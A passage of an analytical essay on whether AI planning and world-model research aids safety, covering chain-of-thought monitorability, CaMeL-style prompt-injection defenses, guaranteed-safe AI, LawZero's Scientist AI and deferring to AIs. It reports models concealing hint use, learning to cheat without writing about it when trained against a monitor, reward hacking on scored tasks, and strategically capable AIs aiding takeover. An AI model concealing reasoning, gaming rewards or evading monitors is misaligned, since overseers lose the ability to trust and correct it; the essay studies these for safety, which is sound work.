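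Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini started from another philosopher's estimate of about a 10% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AGI. That estimate multiplies the probabilities of four steps, and they argued that language agents make three of the steps less likely. Modest reductions in those three probabilities lower the estimate to 1.9%, and large reductions lower it to 0.05%. The reductions are illustrative and already assume that developers will probably use language agents, so the lower estimates depend on the fifth premise as much as on the first.

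### Whether written reasoning reflects the computation

In a scaffold that runs only approved steps, ordinary code forces the agent to follow its plan. A model trained end to end writes reasoning before it acts, but no code checks whether the action matches the reasoning. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discussed an early test of faithfulness by Miles Turpin and colleagues. When a prompt suggested a wrong answer, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for that answer without mentioning the suggestion. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini weren't worried, because they thought agents wouldn't receive biased prompts and because they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4. Neither reason has held up well, since agents read web pages and emails that contain other people's suggestions, and researchers later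 found the effect in much stronger models.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. They also trained a model in six artificial environments where a planted clue pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The model learned to use the clue more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six environments it mentioned it in fewer than 2% of its answers.

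These results weaken the case for readable plans less than they appear to. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. METR repeated the experiment later in 2025 with hints that took calculation to use, and found that the models' reasoning almost always showed them using the hint. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word, so it has to do long calculations in the text. An agent can hardly plan a twelve-step database migration without writing some of it down, but it can decide not to test the backup without mentioning the decision.

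People disagree about how long that will remain true. In a debate under Christiano's essay, one participant cited studies in which models couldn't reliably combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step, and concluded that hidden planning was a long way off. The other side replied that models still get most difficult questions right when told to answer immediately, without written steps. Newer models need written steps only for problems near the limit of their ability, and that limit keeps moving. Another reader, commenting on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, wondered how much of an agent's beliefs and goals text can capture, since people store most of theirs in the brain rather than in sentences.

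Even incomplete reasoning can be useful for supervision if it contains enough for a reader to notice misbehavior, a property called monitorability. In July 2025 about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which called this property a new and fragile opportunity. They argued that monitoring works because models need to write to solve hard problems and tend to write down what they intend even when they don't need to. More training by reward, training that makes the reasoning look good, and designs in which models think without words could each weaken monitorability. The paper asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

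OpenAI published such measurements in December 2025, using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had not noticeably reduced monitorability. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model. A safety case that relies on readable reasoning therefore has to be checked again for every new model.

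### Who checks the plan

Readable plans only help if someone checks them. Companies run too many agents for people to read every plan, so the checker will usually be another model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested having GPT-4 grade each plan for effectiveness and danger, and stopping the agent whenever a plan gets a failing grade.

There is good evidence that a weaker model can monitor a stronger one by reading its reasoning. In a March 2025 study, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o watch a more capable model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the model's reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions. But when the researchers also trained the model to produce reasoning that the monitor approved of, the model eventually learned to cheat without writing about it. A company can use a monitor to catch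 bad plans or to train the model not to make them, but training against the monitor may make it useless for catching them.

Even a good checker produces many false alarms when dangerous plans are rare. Suppose agents write 10,000 plans a month and ten are dangerous. A checker that catches 90% of dangerous plans and flags 2% of harmless ones will raise about 209 alarms, of which nine are real. After dismissing many false alarms, a reviewer may dismiss a real one too.

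Software that asks for permission has the same problem. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how people who have to approve one action after another start approving everything. The remedy is to ask less often and about more important things, and better planning can help. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the example of an email listing ten tasks. An ordinary cautious agent would ask for approval ten times. Their agent, Prudentia, can ask the user once whether the email is trustworthy and then do all ten tasks.

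### Weaker models or more capable agents

Christiano compared two equally capable agents, one with a good scaffold and a small model, the other with a poor scaffold and a large model. He thought the one with the small model was safer because more of its intelligence lies in steps that people designed and can inspect.

Developers don't have to hold ability constant, though. Suppose a large model scores 60 on a set of tasks and a small one scores 45, and a new planning method adds 15 points to either. A developer who needs a score of 60 can now use the small model. A developer who wants the best agent on the market will add the method to the large model and sell an agent that scores 75. The method makes the first developer's product safer but the second's more dangerous, and the leading companies mostly behave like the second developer.

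Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recommended giving agents longer memories and better tools while leaving the reasoning to GPT-4 or something like it, and said explicitly that they weren't recommending faster progress on agents in general. Companies added memory and tools, but also replaced GPT-4 with a series of far stronger models.

The technical half of the premise has some support. OpenAI's December 2025 study found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power overall. OpenAI called this extra computation a "monitorability tax". A company could accept it for its most sensitive work, but a better planning method gives the company no reason to do so.

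### Whether developers keep the design

All four versions of the argument included some admission that readable designs might lose to end-to-end training. Ought was the frankest, saying that a developer can almost always raise the score of a system with meaningful parts on any one measure by training all the parts together, but that the parts then lose their original meaning. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and chess, has a component that looks like a model of the game. But because DeepMind trained its components together to win, that component needn't represent the game in a way a person could interpret. Ought noted that structured systems for vision and language had already lost to end-to-end training.

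Ought hoped that a well-designed system could protect itself if one part reviewed proposed changes and rejected any that made another part harder to understand. It also hoped that trouble with early advanced AI would persuade people to switch to such a system, if somebody had developed the know-how by then. Conjecture accepted that its approach was a slower path to AGI. It compared the difference to the one between Deep Blue, a chess program that required a lot of specialized human work, and AlphaZero, which was in a sense simpler and played far better.

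Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were more hopeful. They expected language agents to outperform the alternatives, to be easier to use, and to appeal to governments and customers who want explanations. They also thought the safety benefits would attract investment. But they conceded that if agents trained by reinforcement learning performed better, investment would go to those agents instead.

In 2023, a commenter on Christiano's essay wrote that the fastest way to better agents was probably more end-to-end training in complicated environments, and predicted that this would produce agents that are hard to audit. Their written reasoning would become less faithful, and the code they write for themselves less readable. The commenter suggested that Christiano support only agents with humanly understandable parts and no end-to-end reward, rather than language-model agents in general. Christiano replied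 that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to performance, probably smaller than the difference RLHF had made. He offered to bet that models would gain more and more from reasoning in writing and from using tools.

Written reasoning and tools became much more valuable, as Christiano expected, but developers got much of that value by training models on outcomes, as the commenter expected.

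Christiano's expectation about cheating was less accurate. In 2023 he wrote that agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, where an agent earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks where it could see how the scoring worked, but in fewer than 1% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. o3 was still far from able to replace people. The cheating that made GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon hard to estimate came a year later.

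Christiano was describing agents whose steps imitate what people would approve, while the agents that cheated had learned from rewards for results. His reasoning about imitative agents may still be sound, but it doesn't apply to most of the agents that companies went on to build. He also recognized the pressure to train on results. In the same discussion, he proposed training on an overseer's opinion of each action instead of its consequences, a form of process supervision, but thought there was a good chance that even this couldn't compete without some use of outcomes.

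This also weakens his claim that progress on scaffolds matters little for systems trained end to end. Developers can train a model on transcripts from a readable planning method, as with ReAct, and the model may then plan in ways nobody can read.

### CaMeL, a plan that code enforces

The best evidence that readable plans make agents safer comes from computer security. An agent that reads emails and web pages may come across instructions from a stranger to do something else, such as forward the user's files. This is called prompt injection. Models trained to ignore such instructions still sometimes obey them, and Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks isn't enough when attackers can keep looking for the other 1%.

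Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, deals with the problem by setting the plan before the agent reads anything untrustworthy. Willison gives the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's latest email and send him a meeting reminder.

1. A "privileged" model sees only the request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program: get the latest email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
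2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It stores the email as a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. To extract the address, the program calls a "quarantined" model. This model reads the email but has no tools, so it can only return an answer.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted email. Before sending anything, it checks a policy, such as one that allows messages only to known contacts. If the address is unfamiliar, it can ask the user.

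The difference from an ordinary agent is easy to write down. Let q be the user's request, r₁, r₂ and so on the results of the agent's actions, and aₜ its action at step t. An ordinary agent chooses

aₜ = M(q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

where M is a model that reads every result, including any instructions hidden there. CaMeL first computes a plan from the request alone and then follows it:

π = P(q), and aₜ = π(r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

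In CaMeL, the plan is a readable program, and the interpreter follows no other instructions. Results can therefore fill in details such as Bob's address and decide which branch the program takes, but they can't add an action that the plan doesn't contain. Security researchers call this control-flow integrity. This guarantee holds whether or not the privileged model reasoned faithfully while writing the program.

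The security results are strong. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, running 949 attacks on each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might have worked.

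The tests used groups of agents. Every attack that still succeeded did so because one agent passed untrusted text to another as part of an instruction, and the second agent used that text to plan. Protecting each agent individually therefore doesn't protect the group. An extended version of the defense, which sends instructions and data between agents separately, stopped every attack in the test.

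Early accounts suggested that this protection barely reduced task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. But Peters-Gill and colleagues later found that, on a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Kolluri and colleagues report losses of up to 30% for this family of defenses on another benchmark. They add that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the protected agent must work without human help, while the unprotected one can take risky actions that a real company would require a person to approve.

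Performance drops most when an agent can't know in advance what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner has to write a complete plan before seeing anything, with a branch for each situation it can foresee, such as a cookie banner covering the page. With this design, the leading models kept at most 57% of their performance, although some small open models improved by up to 19%.

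A binding plan may not be easy to read. For simple tasks with well-defined tools, CaMeL's programs averaged about 52 lines and four branches. For computer use, they averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, and about half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used. An administrator could check the shorter program in a minute or two, but few would read the longer one carefully for every task.

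*Secure-CUA* (2026) preserves more task success by having its agent commit to one step at a time, fixing each action before it reads untrusted content. On 400 web tasks, the agent succeeded 53.55% of the time, nearly matching the 55.12% of an undefended agent, while a CaMeL-style agent succeeded 13.17% of the time. But nobody can read the whole plan beforehand, because it doesn't exist yet. The database administrator would see "halt orders" only when the agent was about to take that step.

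CaMeL also assumes that the planner is trustworthy. It protects the user from untrusted text, but not from a model whose goals conflict with the user's. If such a model wrote a harmful program, the interpreter would run it. The design still helps somewhat, because the model would have to write the harmful action into a program that a checker could inspect before it ran. But safety would again depend on whether the checker could recognize harm in a few hundred lines of code written by a more capable model.

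### Which planning research the argument supports

Research that makes plans binding has the strongest claim to being safety research. For example, an interpreter that blocks any database command that isn't in the approved plan makes an agent safer even if the model's reasoning is unfaithful, and it doesn't make the model better at planning. Studies of monitorability have a similar claim, because people can use them to learn when to stop trusting written reasoning. Work on shorter and clearer plans also qualifies if researchers test whether people catch more errors with them.

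Work that makes these designs more practical addresses the argument's weakest premise, that developers will keep them. In Prudentia, Kolluri and colleagues told the planner which security rules the interpreter would enforce, so that it could choose a route that complied. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without human help than the earlier system it was built on, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions. Much of this skill is useless to an agent without such rules, which limits how much the work improves other agents. However, fewer interventions also give people fewer chances to notice mistakes that the rules don't cover.

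The case for safety researchers to improve general planning skill is weaker. Such improvements may make safe designs more practical, since stronger models lost less performance under CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, and Foerster and colleagues also got better results from stronger planners. But companies are already improving general planning as fast as they can, so safety researchers would add little to that benefit, and the same improvements also help agents whose plans nobody can read or enforce.

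A research group can test whether its method specifically helps agents with readable plans or improves planning in general. It would add the method to two agents, one whose scaffold enforces a readable plan and one that a company trained end to end, and measure task success and the share of planted errors that a checker catches. If the checker catches more errors and only the agent with the enforced plan completes more tasks, the argument in this section supports publishing the method. If both agents complete more tasks and the checker catches no more errors, the group has improved planning in general and would need another reason to publish.

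## World models built for the sake of safety

An interpreter can make an agent follow an approved plan, but the plan may still do damage nobody foresaw. For example, an administrator who approves a database export may not know that it will lock the orders table. Better predictions would help, and three research programmes treat better world models as a route to safer AI. David Dalrymple and others want to prove that an agent's actions are safe in a mathematical model of its surroundings. Yoshua Bengio wants to build a system that predicts but has no goals, and to use it to judge what agents propose. Yann LeCun wants agents to plan with a learned world model under constraints that their designers build in.

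Researchers use the term "world model" for many different things, including video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). In Dalrymple's programme, it means a formal description that an engineer can read and correct. Bengio uses it for a neural network that assigns probabilities to sentences, and LeCun for one that predicts an abstract summary of what a camera will see next.

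### Proving that a plan is safe

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone can't show that a powerful AI system is safe. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognize a test and behave better during it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade in the 1870s, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

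The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check the AI against the specification, and produces either a proof of compliance or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

Suppose three power lines supply a town, and each can carry 100 megawatts (MW). An agent proposes to take one line out of service for an hour of maintenance.

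- The world model puts demand during that hour between 140 and 170 MW. It gives each working line a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of the others.
- The specification requires the chance of a shortage, meaning more demand than the town's supply can meet, to stay below 1 in 10,000.
- The verifier calculates that if either remaining line fails, the other can't carry even 140 MW. The chance of this is 1 − 0.999², or about 0.002, which is 20 times the limit, so it rejects the plan.

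The agent then proposes to start an 80 MW local generator first, which has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. Now one line and the generator can supply 180 MW, so a shortage requires two failures. The chance is about 0.00002, and the verifier accepts the plan. In general, it has to establish that

P_M(violation | plan) ≤ ε

where M is the world model and ε is the limit.

The safety claim depends on M including every effect that matters to the specification. If the two remaining lines hang from the same towers, and a storm brings the towers down once in 1,000 hours, the real risk is about ten times the limit. The proof contains no mistake, but it applies only to a town where the lines hang from separate towers.

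Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using several world models, or a probability distribution over them, and overstating dangers where the modelers are unsure. This can make the verifier too strict to be useful. If the modelers assumed that any two lines might fail together once in 1,000 hours, the verifier would reject even a plan that kept all three lines in service without the generator.

The specification can also be wrong. An agent could meet the one above by disconnecting a district that contains a hospital, since this lowers demand. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to write down what they intend, and that "harm" has no agreed formal definition. Power engineers have long experience of what can go wrong on a grid, but nobody has comparable experience with an agent that can write to anyone on the internet.

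ARIA planned to apply the approach to areas such as energy, transport and healthcare. Experts would write the world model and specification with help from AI assistants. Inside a secure environment, a more capable AI, too dangerous to release, would then produce a controller for the power grid, for example, and a proof that the controller is safe. Ordinary software can check the proof, so no one would have to trust the AI that wrote it. If a safety check failed during operation, the system would switch to a backup controller that performs less well but is safe in more situations. ARIA has since cancelled the award for the machine-learning part and concentrated on the mathematical tools.

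### A predictor without goals

Bengio's programme would supply the knowledge of the world a verifier needs, but it would not produce formal proofs about each action. He founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI. In LawZero's overview, *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and the ability to affect the world. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

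The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Its training data separate facts from claims. If a vendor's website states that a backup tool never loses records, the data include this only as the vendor's claim. The Predictor separately estimates whether the claim is true. LawZero hopes this will let the Predictor learn from human writing without imitating the goals and deceptions in it.

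Training must also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. An AI could learn to do the same if its developers rewarded it whenever its published forecasts proved right. LawZero therefore wants to train the Predictor on a fixed set of past data. Developers must not even choose between two versions by comparing how accurate their forecasts were after release.

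As a safety check, separate code queries the Predictor about the effects of each answer before releasing it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this estimate would cause harm, so the system withholds it. The system compares the risk of answering with the risk of saying nothing. If the risk of saying nothing were 1%, answering would raise the odds of harm about 42-fold. The same check can block an agent's actions. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch, and recommends combining the Predictor's forecast with independent verification.

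LawZero's main result of 2026 is a mathematical safety argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, show that under certain assumptions

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is defined by grouping all possible Predictors by their training scores and taking the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

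They expect R to be tiny because a catastrophe would require the Predictor to underestimate harm on many separate questions in a coordinated way, which random errors almost never do. They expect C to be small because training never rewards consequences, and the safety claim depends on that premise. But they haven't finished an algorithm for separating facts from claims, so nobody can test the argument on a complete system yet.

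The condition on training also leaves gaps. Bengio and colleagues consider a number that moves up or down one step at a time, partly in response to the Predictor's published forecasts. A Predictor that fully satisfies their condition can't steer the number toward +5 from both sides, because it has to treat −5 the same way. It could still steer toward zero, which is its own mirror image. The condition's protection in the real world depends on how many such symmetries exist, which Bengio and colleagues leave open.

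The argument covers hidden goals but not errors caused by a lack of information. A Predictor that has little information about a new kind of cyberattack may underestimate it every time, even without a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues exclude such errors from the argument, along with misuse by people. They also accept that the network might have beliefs it can't express in sentences, so an overseer couldn't ask about them.

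### How a predictor becomes an agent

The most common objection to building a predictor for safety is that anyone can turn it into an agent. Given a goal and a list of possible actions, a short program can ask the predictor about each one and choose

a* = argmaxₐ Q(goal achieved | do a)

where Q is the predictor's probability. The program carries out a*, records what happened and asks again. A language model can suggest the actions. In the database move, it might suggest an export that the predictor gives a 97% chance of finishing by morning and an 8% chance of destroying orders. With the safety check in place, the program rejects this export and tries the next one. A developer who deletes the check has an agent that runs it.

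Bengio doesn't dispute this. In an interview recorded in April 2026, he told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that asking an honest predictor such questions provides a way to act, and that an agentic Scientist AI is the next step in his research. He believes much the same mathematics can show that such an agent is safe. Bengio and colleagues' July paper leaves the safety of agents built on the Predictor to other work. Bengio also conceded to Wiblin that someone could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself.

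An agent built this way could still be safer than one trained end to end, because people could read its goal in the code. But that goal could be wrong. If the program looks for the action most likely to produce a report of no lost orders, that action may be deleting the error log. Removing hidden goals from the predictor doesn't solve the problem of stating goals correctly, which also arises in Dalrymple's programme.

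In LawZero's terms, intelligence is the hard part of an agent to build. Goals and tools are easy to add, and agent developers already have code for both. LawZero could reduce the risk by keeping the Predictor on its own servers and answering only questions about harm. Even then, a malicious user could search for the actions the Predictor rates most harmful, so LawZero would have to restrict who can ask and how often.

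### What a capable agent must know

A predictor can easily become an agent, and an agent may also need a predictor. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent able to achieve a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, even if nobody built one into it.

The proof shows how to extract the world model by watching the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent. Suppose we want to know how often a certain database export fails. We give the agent a choice of two goals: run the export 100 times with at most ten failures, or run it 100 times with more than ten. A competent agent pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve, and its first action reveals which one it chose. We then repeat the choice with other cutoffs. If the agent switches goals at a cutoff of about 20 failures, the failure rate is close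 to 20%.

For each possible result of an action, the error in the extracted probability is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Here P is the true probability and P̂ the extracted one. The agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its success rate on each is at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate. For an event with a probability of 0.5, an agent with n = 51 and δ = 0.1 yields an estimate within about 0.11. With n = 501, the estimate is within about 0.03. So agents that can pursue longer goals must have more accurate world models.

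The bound allows much larger relative errors for rare events. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the possible error for an event with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.007, or seven times the probability. An agent could therefore be good at its tasks while treating a power line failure as impossible. Richens and colleagues suggest using extracted world models to supervise agents, but these models may be least accurate about the unlikely disasters that supervisors care about.

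The theorem assumes a finite, fully observable environment whose rules never change. Richens and colleagues tested their method in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the extracted models were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that can't observe everything and to less general agents. Neither result shows that an agent uses its world model to plan.

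The theorem rules out a general agent that is safe because it knows little about the world. It doesn't rule out Bengio's separation of prediction from agency, because it doesn't address whether a good predictor must have goals. A weather model, for example, can forecast storms without having any goals. Richens and colleagues also observe that an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to find good actions for any well-defined goal. Prediction and agency therefore use the same knowledge, and keeping them separate depends on how people train and use the system.

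Agents that optimize only the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can do its task perfectly while its behavior reveals nothing about how the world works. A designer could put the world model in a separate component that people can inspect and use one of these agents to carry out individual steps. But the complete system would pursue multi-step goals, so the theorem could apply to it.

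### Planning under built-in constraints

LeCun doesn't try to keep prediction and planning apart. He shared the Turing Award with Bengio, but he thinks today's AI systems pose no catastrophic risk to humanity, according to HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume afirmă că a devenit mult mai*, a Romanian article about a Fortune interview with Bengio. For safety, LeCun wants machines that do what their designers specify, and he doubts language models can become such machines.

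LeCun left Meta to found AMI, which builds world models meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he raised about $1 billion in AMI's first funding round.

LeCun set out his design in a 2022 position paper and later called it objective-driven AI. The agent predicts where each possible sequence of actions leads, and chooses the one with the lowest total cost that breaks no constraint:

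minimize Σ C(sₜ), subject to g(sₜ) ≤ 0, where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

The function f is the learned world model, C measures how far the state is from completing the task, and g represents the constraints. For example, a warehouse robot might have to keep its arm at least 50 centimeters from any person. The robot can act only on plans that satisfy this constraint, whereas a language model trained to refuse dangerous requests can sometimes be prompted to comply. This protection depends on the world model and the constraints correctly identifying which plans are dangerous.

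*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes LeCun's preferred kind of world model, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). JEPA turns observations into a list of numbers called a representation and learns to predict the representation of what comes next, rather than every pixel. A robot can then ignore the flicker of a ceiling light and predict where a box will fall. But to constrain the robot's distance to a person, the designer has to find out which part of the representation stands for that distance.

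Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, worked out when this is possible for a version called LeJEPA. It trains a network to give similar representations to related observations, such as nearby frames of a video, while keeping the representations spread out in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Suppose that a few hidden variables, such as positions and speeds, determine everything the camera sees. If these variables are independent and Gaussian and change in a simple way from frame to frame, perfect training recovers them, apart from a rotation or reflection. The recovered variables are then

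h(z) = Qz

where z is the list of true variables and Q is the rotation or reflection. A designer could use labeled examples to find the direction that stands for speed and then limit it.

Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among the worlds they consider, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee. Many variables that matter for safety aren't Gaussian. A person is either in the robot's path or not, and a valve is usually open or closed. They also proved that planning with the recovered variables is as good as planning with the true ones, but only when the cost function stays the same under every rotation. A limit on one particular variable, such as speed, fails this condition, so the designer has to find the direction that corresponds to that variable first.

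Their bound for imperfect training applies to the average error, which isn't enough for safety because a planner searching for efficient plans may find the cases where the world model is wrong. Suppose 200 unsafe plans would finish a job faster than any safe one, and the world model has an independent 1% chance of misclassifying each of them as safe. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, and the planner will then choose an unsafe plan because it is faster. More thorough search makes this worse unless the constraints leave a wide margin or the agent avoids plans for which the world model's predictions are uncertain.

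### What ordinary agent developers could take

LeCun's programme has the largest immediate spillover, because planning is its purpose. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a JEPA with only 15 million parameters that learns from raw video. The model performed competitively on several simulated control tasks and planned up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pre-trained networks. A robotics company could use the method without adding safety constraints. The code for Klindt and colleagues' paper is public too. The spillover matters less for agents that work mainly with text and computer commands, such as the one moving a database. A safety funder would also add little to a line of research that investors already support with about $1 billion.

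Scientist AI has had little spillover so far because LawZero has published requirements and proofs but no frontier-scale Predictor. If it succeeds, its spillover could be much larger than that of the other two programmes. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that a guardrail AI must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so protecting people from the leading agents would require a predictor at the frontier. He also told Wiblin that Scientist AI might be more capable than current systems because its training focuses on what is true. Agent developers would want that capability even without the guardrail. Scientist AI would also add to the planning overhang, since any agent could consult it.

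A lack of money may delay this. LawZero had raised about $35 million by April 2026, and training a frontier model would cost billions. A company that paid for the training would probably want to sell agents. LawZero therefore has to decide who may use the Predictor before it trains a large one, because it can't recall the weights once others have them.

How much guaranteed-safe AI research helps agent developers in general depends on the component. A verifier for power-grid plans is little use to an agent that writes emails, and the grid's world model is nearly as specialized. But a general AI that writes accurate world models for any field would be valuable to every agent developer. ARIA recognized this when it called the machine-learning work potentially dual-use and warned of substantial misuse risks. Its remaining work on formal tools is safer in this respect, although models trained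 with a proof checker may also get better at other kinds of reasoning.

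## Advancing only the capabilities that safety work needs

Supporters of selective acceleration want to improve only the abilities that AI needs to help with safety, so that these arrive before more dangerous ones. They hope this will avoid the kind of spillover that LawZero's Predictor could cause.

### Deferring to AI

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny make a detailed case for this in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026. By deferring, they mean letting AIs do virtually all the work of building aligned successors, handling other risks and making strategic decisions. They think deferring in a hurry would be hugely risky and would much prefer to buy more time. If a developer can't buy time, they recommend deferring to AIs that are barely capable enough, roughly as good as top human experts. Such AIs might already work more than 30 times as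 fast as people. Smarter ones would be harder to oversee and more likely to scheme, which means secretly pursuing their own goals.

A developer can defer to AIs at that level only if they have the right mix of skills. Greenblatt and Stastny want them to be good at messy conceptual research, at anticipating safety problems, and at making strategic decisions when feedback is poor. Companies have less reason to train these skills than skills they can test quickly. If these skills lag, the developer has to wait for them, and by then its AIs may be far better than people at other things.

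Suppose AIs will be able to automate safety work in 36 months and will reach some dangerous milestone in 42. A project brings the first date forward by four months and the second by one. The gap between them grows from six months to

(42 − 1) − (36 − 4) = 9 months

Anyone whose work doesn't benefit from these AIs still loses a month.

Greenblatt and Stastny tentatively estimate an over 90% chance that well-prepared AIs could manage the remaining risks with about a month's lead. If that is right, the three extra months in this example add little. The developer benefits more from being able to defer to weaker AIs, which are less likely to scheme.

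They suggest training on tasks that require good judgment but are easy to score, such as forecasting and games in which the player is very unsure how the world works. Developers could also pay experts to produce examples, or test which kinds of training happen to improve a skill and do more of them.

### Strategic competence

Wei Dai's *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026) is the version closest to planning. Dai hopes that AIs with good enough strategic judgment would realize that recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build ever more capable AIs, is too dangerous to continue. They could then advise people on how to arrange a global pause and help carry it out.

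Dai previously focused on making AIs better at philosophy so that they could help align their successors, but he worries that this may be too hard. Like philosophy, high-level strategy gets little feedback from reality, but its aim is clearer, and developers can build up to it from smaller strategic problems that are easier to train on.

He prefers this to having AIs refuse to do capability research. An AI that isn't strategically competent may never decide to refuse, and a company could probably train the refusal away. In his proposal, the AIs work with people who want a pause.

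The proposal is for people who are fairly confident that near-human-level AIs will be aligned but worry about what follows. Dai warns that if those AIs are misaligned, being better at strategy could help them take over. An AI that can predict how governments will respond to a treaty proposal can also predict how they will respond to a takeover attempt.

How confident someone needs to be depends on the stakes. If p is the probability that the AIs are aligned, G the reduction in risk if they are, and L the increase if they aren't, the project reduces risk only if

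p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L)

If better strategy lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points with aligned AIs and raises it by 6 with misaligned ones, it reduces the overall risk only if p, the probability that the AIs are aligned, exceeds 75%.

Commenters doubted that the problem is a lack of strategic skill. One pointed out that many people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but can't coordinate the world to stop it. Another thought ordinary reasoning would be enough, since a model could recommend slowing down on the grounds that experts disagree sharply about the danger. A third expected strategic competence to improve along with general capability, and thought deliberate work was needed instead on advice that rival companies and governments can all verify and trust.

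Companies might also train their models to underestimate the risks of further progress. They will have the best models and the most computing power, so they can use their models' strategic skill to lobby against a pause. Tools that help groups of people think through strategy might carry less risk than an AI that strategizes on its own, though companies could use those too.

### The case against selective acceleration

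The critic who raised the consistency objection to safety-motivated capability research has several other doubts about proposals like these. Current AIs have poor judgment, struggle with messy conceptual questions, and are unreliable when nobody can check the answer. These weaknesses hold back AI research in general as well as safety research, so fixing them would speed up both.

Even a skill as narrow as philosophy may be hard to advance alone, because narrow training can have broad effects. Training on logic puzzles has improved models' scores on unrelated math tests. Chain of thought, which looked like a minor trick at first, also had broad effects. The critic would reconsider if someone showed a method that advanced a narrow skill in a language model and couldn't be used for other skills.

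The critic also thinks that a lack of trust will limit deferral more than a lack of skill. Models still flatter users and depart from their developers' guidelines, and a developer shouldn't hand over safety research to a model it can't trust, however skilled it is. Models may become more skilled with scale anyway, so working directly on alignment could do as much to make deferral possible, with less spillover.

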